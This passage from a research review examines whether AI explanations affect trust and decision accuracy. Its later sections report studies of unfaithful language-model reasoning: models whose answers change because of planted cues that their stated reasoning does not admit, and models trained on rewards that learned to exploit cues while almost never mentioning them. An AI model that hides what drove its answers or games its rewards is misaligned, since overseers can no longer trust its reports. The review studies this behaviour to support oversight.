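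The evidence for this pattern is weak. The difference between the groups changed significantly across the three maps, but it was not quite significant on any single map. Everyone also saw the maps in the same order, so the gap could have closed because of something about the third map rather than the extra experience.

The explanation made no overall difference to trust as measured by the questionnaires, but people rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy after seeing it make an error. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that questionnaires are not sensitive enough to detect small changes in trust. If trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, another possibility is that the explanation affected only reliance. People who had heard that the robot would avoid the comets may have seen less need to keep looking, without trusting the robot more.

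The explanation could also make the robot look worse. People who had heard it and then saw the robot enter a forbidden square were the most likely to say that it was malfunctioning. They knew what the robot was supposed to do, while people who hadn't heard the explanation had no particular reason to think that entering the square was a mistake.

### Clinicians

Professionals might respond differently from paid volunteers, and medicine is the most studied profession. Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed the research up to March 2023. Of 778 papers, only ten measured how explanations affect practising clinicians’ trust.

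| Effect of explanations on trust | Studies | Clinicians in each study |
|---|---|---|
| Increased it | 5 | 10, 31, 86, 295 and one unstated |
| Increased or reduced it, depending on the explanation | 2 | 24 and 41 |
| No effect | 2 | 13 and 223 |
| No clear conclusion | 1 | 2 |
| Only reduced it | 0 | – |

Rosenbacke says most of the studies found an increase, which is true only if the two with mixed results count as increases. Counting studies this way also gives a study of two physicians the same weight as one of 295, and it hides large differences in what the researchers did.

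Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 physicians in three Taiwanese hospitals. Those who found an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it, but these two opinions can be linked even if explanations have no effect on trust. Evans and colleagues showed pathologists images in which an AI had highlighted the areas that mattered to its prediction, then asked whether the explanations had increased their trust. About 70% agreed and 10% disagreed. People aren't always good judges of what changed their minds, though, and asking so directly can encourage them to say yes.

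Gaube and colleagues ran a more direct test. They showed 223 physicians X-rays with or without annotations that explained the advice, and found little or no effect on trust. This was the largest study in the table that compared clinicians with and without explanations. The largest study that reported an increase in trust was a survey. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. The evidence that explanations raise clinicians' trust is therefore weaker than "five out of ten" suggests, although there is no sign that explanations generally reduce it.

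### Why the results differ

Some of the variation in results probably comes from the quality of the AI systems. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and Peters, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments and found that explanations often increase trust. The exceptions, in which trust stayed the same or fell, tended to involve AI of low or medium accuracy. Those responses are appropriate if the explanations exposed real faults. An experimenter can therefore get a different answer about the effect of explanations just by choosing a better or worse model.

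The timing of an explanation also affects trust, at least in cars. In an experiment published in 2019 by a team led by Lionel Robert at the University of Michigan, people rode in a simulated self-driving car that met events such as a swerving vehicle or a police car coming up behind. The car either explained its plan before it acted, explained itself afterwards, acted without explanation, or asked the driver's permission. According to the University of Michigan Robotics Institute's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, explanations increased trust only when they came before the action. Drivers also preferred that version, and thought the car less intelligent when it asked permission. Their anxiety and mental workload did not differ across the four versions.

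Robert compares the car to a friend who is running late. If the friend calls beforehand, you can come to trust them more, but an excuse afterwards at best limits the loss of trust. An explanation given in advance is also a prediction, and the driver sees it come true a few seconds later. But the experiment had no version in which the car announced what it was about to do without saying why, so the warning alone may have produced the benefit. Early timing also isn't enough by itself, since Rosenthal and Carter's participants heard the explanation before the robot moved and did not rate the robot as more trustworthy.

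Complex explanations can have no effect because people don't read them. In two studies of clinicians who prescribe cancer drugs, both in Rosenbacke's review, Naiseh and colleagues found that the clinicians skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant to the case. Some said they would avoid the tool altogether because its explanations took so much effort. The clinicians found it easiest to follow counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the AI to give another answer, and explanations that cited similar cases.

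Small changes in form can matter even within one type of explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares two sorts of counterfactual. A point counterfactual names one value that would change the result, such as an income of £30,000, and an interval counterfactual gives a range of values. Only the interval version made people rely on the system significantly more than they did without explanations, and the increase disappeared when the researchers hid some of the key information about each case. Trust ratings may be less sensitive to form than reliance is. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that total trust scores rose from their baseline whether an optimisation program was explained with rules, pictures or sentences. However, rules produced significant gains on five of the questionnaire's six subscales, and sentences on only one.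 Familiarity scores also rose, which might happen on a second encounter with any program.

The findings on expertise seem to conflict. In Truss and colleagues' experiment, the people who gained most were those who had seen the fewest AI explanations before. Novices were also the most easily swayed in the loan-approval task, while experts' trust stayed calibrated to the two AI systems they used. Yet Kroeger and colleagues found the lowest trust among people with low digital literacy who received purely technical explanations. The wording of the explanations may account for the difference. Truss and colleagues gave beginners a chart and a plain account of what it meant, whereas a beginner who gets only the technical part has little basis for judging the AI. Experts have other grounds for their opinions and may need explanations less. For instance, Gaube and colleagues' annotations improved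 the diagnoses of physicians who weren't specialists in X-rays but not those of radiologists, although neither group's confidence in its own diagnoses changed.

The evidence on stakes is the thinnest, and the best of it comes from the NASA pilot study. For half the aircraft in each scenario, the planner could find only poor options, with a 40–65% chance of landing at the first attempt. When the planner showed a low risk, pilots looked into alternative airports 37–38% of the time, compared with 74% with the basic version. When it showed a high risk, they did so 76–78% of the time, whether or not it gave reasons. They seem to have believed the planner's risk estimate but not that it had found the best option, so the added information did less to make them rely on its recommendations when a wrong choice would matter most. Even then, the danger was mainly that a simulated aircraft would have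 to circle and try again. Lee and See's definition of trust requires some vulnerability, and a pilot in a laboratory has much less at risk than one responsible for a real aircraft.

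## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Explanations raise people's trust in AI slightly, but this helps them only if trust rises more for right answers than for wrong ones. Most experiments test this indirectly, by comparing how many decisions people get right with and without explanations. People get only slightly more decisions right when the AI's advice comes with an explanation than when they see the advice alone.

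### What explanations add to advice

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people made better decisions with an AI that explained its answers than with no AI, but did no better than people who saw only the AI's answers. The analysis covered nine papers, so it could easily have missed a small effect. It also found that explanations worked better for text than for tables of data, according to the 2023 review *Explain To Decide*.

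The current estimate comes from Felix Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which covers 27 papers. In all the experiments, people chose between set options, and Haag measured performance by the share they got right.

| Comparison | Participants | Average difference, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
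| AI with explanations, against AI without them | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Only the comparison with unexplained AI isolates the effect of the explanations, and that effect is very small, at 0.09 standard deviations. A person picked at random from the group with explanations would outscore a person picked at random from the group without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. If people's scores typically vary by ten percentage points, explanations add less than one right decision in a hundred. Atf and Lewis's average correlation implies that trust rises by about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times the gain in scores, although the two figures come from different sets of studies.

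The true effect may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or excluding many participants after the fact. The average gain from explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, and its interval just includes zero.

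Changing the type of explanation doesn't seem to help much either. The average gain was 0.11 for explanations that show which inputs mattered most, 0.07 for those that cite similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences were not significant. Some experiments, such as *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), do report clearer benefits. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a more typical result, in which an AI's predictions tended to help people choose between two options but explanations of the predictions added nothing.

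A real gain in accuracy would not prove that people had become better at spotting mistakes. Suppose a person and an AI answer 100 questions with two options each. The AI gets 80 right and the person 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 44 questions, of which the AI gets 32 right and the person 12. Now suppose that explanations persuade the person to switch to the AI's answer in a quarter of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. The person gains eight right answers and loses three, so accuracy rises by five percentage points with no improvement in judgement. In general, switching in this way in an extra fraction *f* of disagreements changes accuracy by *f*(*p* − *h*), where *p* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's.

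This formula also suggests a better experiment, in which the person and the AI are equally accurate. Blindly accepting the AI's answers then gains nothing, so any improvement must come from better judgement. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reviewed earlier experiments of this kind. Explanations did not improve accuracy beyond what the AI's predictions achieved alone. They seemed to make people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, and when the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have done without it.

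### People who know the task

Someone who could always tell when to follow an AI would do better with it than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for this in 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without one, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result.

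This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because it compares experiments that differed in many other ways and averages over conditions that might change how explanations work, such as whether participants received outcome feedback. It is more informative about who benefits from an AI's advice. When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together did better than either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

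Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks below.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. The dermatologist who noticed that an AI was relying on the wrong part of an image also had expertise in the task. The difference in accuracy between the person and the AI probably matters too. Someone who is right only 55% of the time will usually be wrong when they overrule an AI that is right 73% of the time, so they need unusually good judgement just to do as well as the AI alone. Explanations are often meant for people who know less than the AI, but these people are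 the least able to use explanations to catch its mistakes.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, published results from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract their data. As before, people with an AI beat people alone, by 0.53, but did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

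That result qualifies the earlier finding that explanations make no difference, but it doesn't show that they improve judgement. The gain is measured against people working alone, and deferring more often to a more accurate AI would produce the same gain. The analysis was also exploratory, and the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

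### Empty and wrong explanations

Evidence is mixed for the impression route's prediction that empty explanations raise trust nearly as much as real ones. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a song had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect how the AI reached its answer. Participants leaned towards their own intuitions, and those given bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those given none. Apparently, a plausible explanation can also give people something to disagree with.

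*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) found slightly more support for the impression route. In the study, 160 people classified pictures of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. After a pretest, one group continued without help, while the others received advice from the language model GPT-4o. The advice was always right, but one group saw it with correct explanations and another with wrong ones. A wrong explanation might name the right style but justify it with features of a different one. The researchers made sure that nobody could spot the error from the picture alone, although participants could open a description of the three styles at any time. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

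| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy in the main task | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles | Stated trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% | 46.3% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 44.7% |
| Answer with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% | 48.8% |
| Answer with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% | 47.1% |

Trust was slightly higher with explanations than with the answer alone, and almost as high with wrong explanations as with correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations increase trust whether or not they are correct. The results suggest this effect, but the differences are only a few points, too small to establish it. People who had not used the AI also reported more trust than people who saw its answers without explanations.

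Wrong explanations had a clearer effect on decisions, causing people to under-rely on the AI. The AI was always right, so rejecting its advice was always a mistake. People did this about 14% of the time with wrong explanations and 7.5% of the time with correct ones, a significant difference. Users were only partly at fault, since someone who notices that the reasons don't fit the answer has grounds to doubt it.

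Wrong explanations also seem to have affected what people learned. People who received them later described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only the AI's answers (54.6% against 62.4%, p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests), but their scores were not significantly lower than those of people who had no AI. According to the abstract, wrong explanations damaged people's ability to do the task alone, but the main test of this found no significant difference. People given wrong explanations still improved by 11 percentage points between the pretest and the final test.

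Explanations can also teach people. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) is about explanations that compare the AI's choice with the answer a person would probably have given. For example, if most people would guess that a rash is psoriasis, a medical program might say why it is eczema instead. This addresses the user's mistake, whereas an ordinary explanation may be correct but leave the misunderstanding in place.

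In an earlier experiment, reported in *Can You Explain That?* (2019), players tried to find an image by asking a machine questions about it. Wrong explanations could severely reduce their success, sometimes because players stopped believing a right answer. Correct explanations did not generally improve it, but they did help when most of the machine's answers were wrong, apparently because players could see which answers to doubt and ask further questions. Experiments with a very accurate AI may therefore fail to show the value of explanations that help people find errors, because there are few errors to find.

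### Used cars and convoys

A single explanation may make someone both more careful and more trusting. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Each person made 12 judgements with advice from an AI, and about half also saw how the car's features had affected the AI's estimate. The AI was originally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it produce clear errors. They counted how often people switched from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one, and how often they switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one.

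Matschak and colleagues found that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and that people who saw it as more transparent adopted fewer of its errors, other things being equal. But explanations also made people think the AI was more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and both views were associated with adopting more errors. They did not find comparable effects on how often people accepted corrections that were right. If they are right about the causes, explanations encourage people to scrutinize the AI but also give them reasons not to. These effects could cancel out, which would explain why so many experiments find no overall change.

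The evidence for the separate effects is weaker than it looks, because the researchers assigned only the explanations at random. They measured perceived transparency, competence and responsibility with a questionnaire after the 12 judgements. Participants who had often followed the AI might then have rated it as competent to justify doing so. They never learned which answers were right, so they had little else to base their ratings on.

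Researchers working for the US Army had already found that more transparency does not always lead to better decisions. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. When something threatened the route, an agent called RoboLeader could suggest another. Different groups saw different amounts of the agent's reasoning. The researchers measured complacency partly by how many of its wrong suggestions participants accepted.

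In one experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. But when the agent added ambiguous information, complacency increased, performance fell and trust became less well calibrated. In the other experiment, participants had information about both routes. The agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more.

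This is probably because reasons are most useful when they contain something the operator doesn't already know. Participants who couldn't see what was happening on the alternative route needed the agent's reasoning to judge its suggestion, while those who could see both routes didn't. The ambiguous information may have had the opposite effect because interpreting it was harder than accepting the suggestion. Wright and colleagues conclude that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm from confusing explanations. For designers, this could mean improving the map before adding more reasoning.

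### When checking costs less than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance on AI is often a choice rather than an unavoidable failure of human thinking. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, so explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking much easier than doing the task alone.

A simplified version of the argument shows why many explanations fail. Suppose a right answer is worth *B* and the AI is wrong a fraction *q* of the time. Checking gains at most *qB* on average, so it is worthwhile only if the effort is less than that. Checking without an explanation usually means doing the whole task, which takes effort *s*, while checking with one takes effort *e*.

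- If *s* is less than *qB*, the person will check even without an explanation.
- If *e* is more than *qB*, the person won't check even with one.
- If *qB* lies between *e* and *s*, the explanation turns someone who would have accepted the answer blindly into someone who checks it.

The researchers tested their account with mazes. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits, only one of which was reachable from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

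| Maze and explanation | Effort of checking | Over-reliance compared with the AI's answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze (10 by 10), highlighted path | Low with or without the path | No clear difference |
| Medium maze (25 by 25), highlighted path | Higher without the path | No clear difference |
| Large maze (50 by 50), highlighted path | Much higher without the path | Lower |
| Any size, written directions such as "left, up, right" | High even with the directions | No clear difference |

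The highlighted path did not help in the medium maze, although the researchers had expected it to. They suggest that this maze wasn't hard enough. In the large maze, explanations also improved overall accuracy. The written directions gave the same route as the highlighted path but took much more effort to follow, and people who received them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who received no explanation. This also counts against the impression route, because the written directions should have increased over-reliance if the mere presence of an explanation made people trust the AI.

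Making the mistake more obvious reduced over-reliance further. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. With so few people, the true rate may not be zero, but the result suggests that people rarely accept an answer they can easily see is wrong.

The researchers also varied the benefit of being right by paying 114 people a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each large maze they solved correctly. With an AI that is wrong one time in five, checking could earn at most a fifth of a cent per maze on average at the lower rate and ten cents at the higher one. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher, as the account predicts. In a final experiment, 76 people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

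This account makes sense of several other results. Some earlier experiments used explanations that were almost as much work to check as the original task. For example, checking a list of the calories in each ingredient of a meal means estimating the calories again. The pilots in NASA's experiment looked into alternative airports less often when the planner reported a low risk, which fits the account because checking would then seem less likely to reveal a better option. The account also implies that experiments with poorly paid volunteers may overstate how much professionals over-rely on AI, since professionals have more to lose from a mistake. But professionals may also have less time to check, which would increase their over-reliance.

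Mazes are an unusually favourable case, though. The highlighted path is close to a proof, because if it reaches an exit without crossing a wall, the exit is correct. Few real explanations work like this. A legal research program can quote the clause that supports its answer, and a lawyer can look it up. But a bank's program can't prove that an applicant will repay a loan, however clearly it lists the factors behind its prediction. According to the subtitle of *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), explanations "rarely enable complementary performance", meaning that they rarely help people and AI together do better than either alone. The maze experiments were also designed so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A real system can give a clear and convincing reason for a mistake, and making that reason easy to check doesn't help if the check misses the mistake.

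### Making people think first

Designers can use "cognitive forcing" to make it harder to accept an AI's answer without thinking, rather than making the answer easier to check. A program might ask users to commit to their own answer before showing the AI's, or make them wait before it displays an explanation. The idea comes from research on fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and is meant to interrupt the fast kind. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) presents it as a remedy for people's tendency to avoid the mental effort that explanations demand.

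Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, it made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, but also less likely to accept its right ones. These effects can cancel out. With explanations, the invented user from earlier accepted 64 of an AI's 80 right answers and 16 of its 20 wrong ones, and so made 68 correct decisions. If forcing reduced those acceptances to 58 and 10, the user would still make 68 correct decisions, by accepting 58 right answers and rejecting 10 wrong ones. Over-reliance would fall from 80% to 50%, but under-reliance would rise from 20% to 27.5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error does more harm.

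Forcing also makes people feel worse about the system. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose the design its users preferred would therefore tend to pick one that left them worse at catching mistakes. But people who dislike a system may work around its safeguards or stop using it. An operator in an emergency also has no time for a compulsory delay, so forcing suits less urgent decisions.

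Cognitive forcing makes people put some effort into thinking. Once they have worked out their own answer, they may find it easier to notice when they disagree with the AI. They still need a way to decide who is right, which forcing doesn't provide. Combining it with an explanation that people can check might provide one.

### Is explaining opaque AI a mistake?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that these problems go deeper than poor design. They say the field suffers from two paradoxes, two conceptual confusions and five false assumptions, and that trying to reform it could make matters worse. They criticise explanations added afterwards to complex, opaque models to build users' trust, but they do not object to models simple enough for experts to understand directly, or to tools that help engineers find faults.

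Afroogh and colleagues argue, in part, that explanations of opaque models are always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. An explanation added to an opaque model usually comes from a second, simpler model that approximates the original. If the second model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be opaque, and people could use the second model instead. If it doesn't match, the explanation is unfaithful to some degree.

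They also cite a review by Hoffman of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021. It sorted the systems' explanations into seven kinds, from basic surface features to interactive ones that adapt to the user. Interactive explanations contributed most to users' understanding, but few systems offered them. Most systems' explanations were too shallow to give users the understanding that trust should be based on.

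Haag's results fit this criticism reasonably well. Most of the explanations in that meta-analysis were of the added kind, and in the most careful studies the explanations barely improved decisions. But a small average effect doesn't show that the approach is incoherent, and the argument about faithfulness is weaker than it seems. A map of the London Underground distorts distances and leaves out most of the city, but passengers can still use it to change trains. Likewise, an approximate explanation may be accurate enough to reveal that a medical AI is relying on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Researchers can test whether an explanation is accurate enough for a particular purpose.

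Explanations reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, but this result supports much of what the critics recommend. The highlighted path was useful because people could check it against the maze. It could not be a faithful account of how the AI had found the exit, because the AI was simulated. Checking the path is closer to verifying an output than to understanding a system, and Afroogh and colleagues want research to put more effort into verification. The convoy experiments are a better reply to the critics, because the agent's reasoning helped people avoid accepting bad suggestions when they lacked other information.

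Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts test AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the ones that perform well. Ferrario and Loi would agree that testing is the way to measure reliability. But even if a diagnostic program is certified as right 95% of the time, a doctor still needs something to check in each case to judge whether the program is wrong about that patient.

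## Can a language model's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

A language model's account of its reasoning can help people find mistakes, but it isn't a reliable record of what produced the answer. The expert system MYCIN printed the rules it had used. A language model has no such rules, so it generates an explanation the way it generates any other text, one fragment at a time. Its training also favours answers people like, so the explanation can be convincing even when it doesn't describe how the model produced the answer.

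A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is text a language model writes before its answer, while a post-hoc explanation comes after the answer and argues for it. There is more reason to think the trace reflects how the model reached its answer, because the answer depends partly on the text before it. But users of the main commercial systems don't usually see the trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries of it instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

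### Planting a cue

Researchers can test an explanation by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language models don't always say what they think* (2023). They added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers but did not appear in the stated reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a recent version of the test, which works as follows:

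1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick a wrong option at random and ask the question again with a cue that favours it, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the option in the cue.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the cue. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which it does.

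If 100 answers switch after a cue is added and the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 40 of them, the rate is 40%. In the other 60, a reader would see an argument for C and no sign that the professor influenced the answer. A few switches may be coincidences, but the cue is the only thing the researcher changed, so it probably caused most of them.

Another method is to edit a model's reasoning and check whether its final answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the edited part. Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

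### How often models mention the cue

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a cue changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the reasoning in 10,276 cases where a cue had changed the answer, and found the cue acknowledged in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size.

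The higher figures don't show that models became more honest in a year. DeepSeek-R1 took versions of the same test in both studies, and its rate in Young's was 74.8%, about 36 percentage points higher than in the earlier one. Young suggests that the cues were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model itself may have changed.

Rates also depend on the cue and on how the reasoning is judged. Young compared Claude Sonnet 4's judgements with those of a second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

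| What the cue says about the wrong option | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt label it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from an answer key that someone accessed without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

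The two methods' results differ most for the professor cue. The keyword search accepted any matching mention, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Models apparently often mentioned the professor but didn't present that opinion as the reason for their answer. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, found an even larger difference between cues. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) makes the same general point in its title. A single faithfulness rate therefore means little without a description of the test.

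Users who see only the final answer learn even less. Young's keyword search found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A more ordinary explanation is that the prompts asked the models to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Even a full trace may include reasoning generated after the model has settled on its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that examined models' internal activity and found that some of them settled on an answer early.

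A model's stated reasons can be true even if it fails the cue test. It might switch to C partly because of the professor and partly because of a real argument for C, then write down only the argument. Some researchers argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that incomplete reasoning can still help people monitor a model if it relates to the behaviour they are worried about. But people who rely on it this way need to know what kinds of influence it tends to leave out.

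### Training models to report what influenced them

The evidence that training can help models report their reasoning more accurately is encouraging but limited. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a model for its final answers modestly improved the faithfulness of its stated reasoning, but the gains then levelled off. When this training taught models to exploit the cues for reward, their reasoning mentioned the cues less than 2% of the time. This isn't surprising, because rewarding answers does nothing to encourage accurate reports of how the model reached them.

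*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when its explanations match what affected its decisions. The researchers change one factor in a prompt, then record whether the model's decision changes and whether its explanation mentions the factor. The model earns the reward if both happen or neither does, so it should learn to mention the factors that affected its decision and omit the others. Training can cover only the factors someone thought to vary, so the researchers plan to test whether this behavior carries over to new data and new kinds of change.

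Some newer models do report more. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored about 15 points higher than DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than its older relative QwQ-32B. These comparisons used the same cues and the same judge, so they are fairer than comparing Young's rates with Chen's. However, developers change many things from one model to the next, so we can't tell which change helped.

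### Longer explanations and confident wording

Readers can't see whether an explanation is faithful, so they may judge it by its length and tone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers. Of the participants, 122 saw the models' usual explanations, and the other 179 saw explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", with no reasons.

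Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people had rated the right one as more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, where guessing would give 50%. There was moderate statistical evidence of no real difference between long explanations and none. The models' internal probabilities for their answers scored 75% to 78% on the same measure, so they contained useful information about uncertainty that the models' ordinary explanations did not convey.

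People were better at judging the model's accuracy when its wording matched its internal probabilities, so that it sounded unsure about doubtful answers and sure about likely ones. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting responses whose wording already matched, so they did not test a system that adjusts its wording as it answers. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you which other option is right.

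Those experiments used older models, but newer research also finds that tone can mislead. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI-written chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers planted a single error in most chains and varied how confident the wording was.

| Error in the reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
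|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing premise or step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust fell when the reasoning was flawed, so readers weren't accepting everything they read. But confident wording made them less likely to report an error, even though it didn't change how much they said they trusted the system, so a trust questionnaire would have missed this effect.

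Readers' difficulty with missing steps is a particular problem for language models, because their stated reasoning can leave out a cue that affected the answer. Park's participants could at least compare the text with the picture and the description. Someone using a model that has searched the web may never see the sentence that changed its answer.

### Showing or hiding the reasoning

Palod and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people judge its answers. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The five groups, of 25 people each, saw different explanations.

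| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Post-hoc argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Post-hoc arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues found that one-sided arguments raised people's acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. They conclude that both persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, but their figures support this only for one-sided arguments. Arguments for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by about seven points. This design is promising, but each group judged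 only 100 wrong answers, so the difference could easily be chance.

The participants were poor judges of which text came from the model's actual reasoning. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though a different model had written the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of those they accepted were right.

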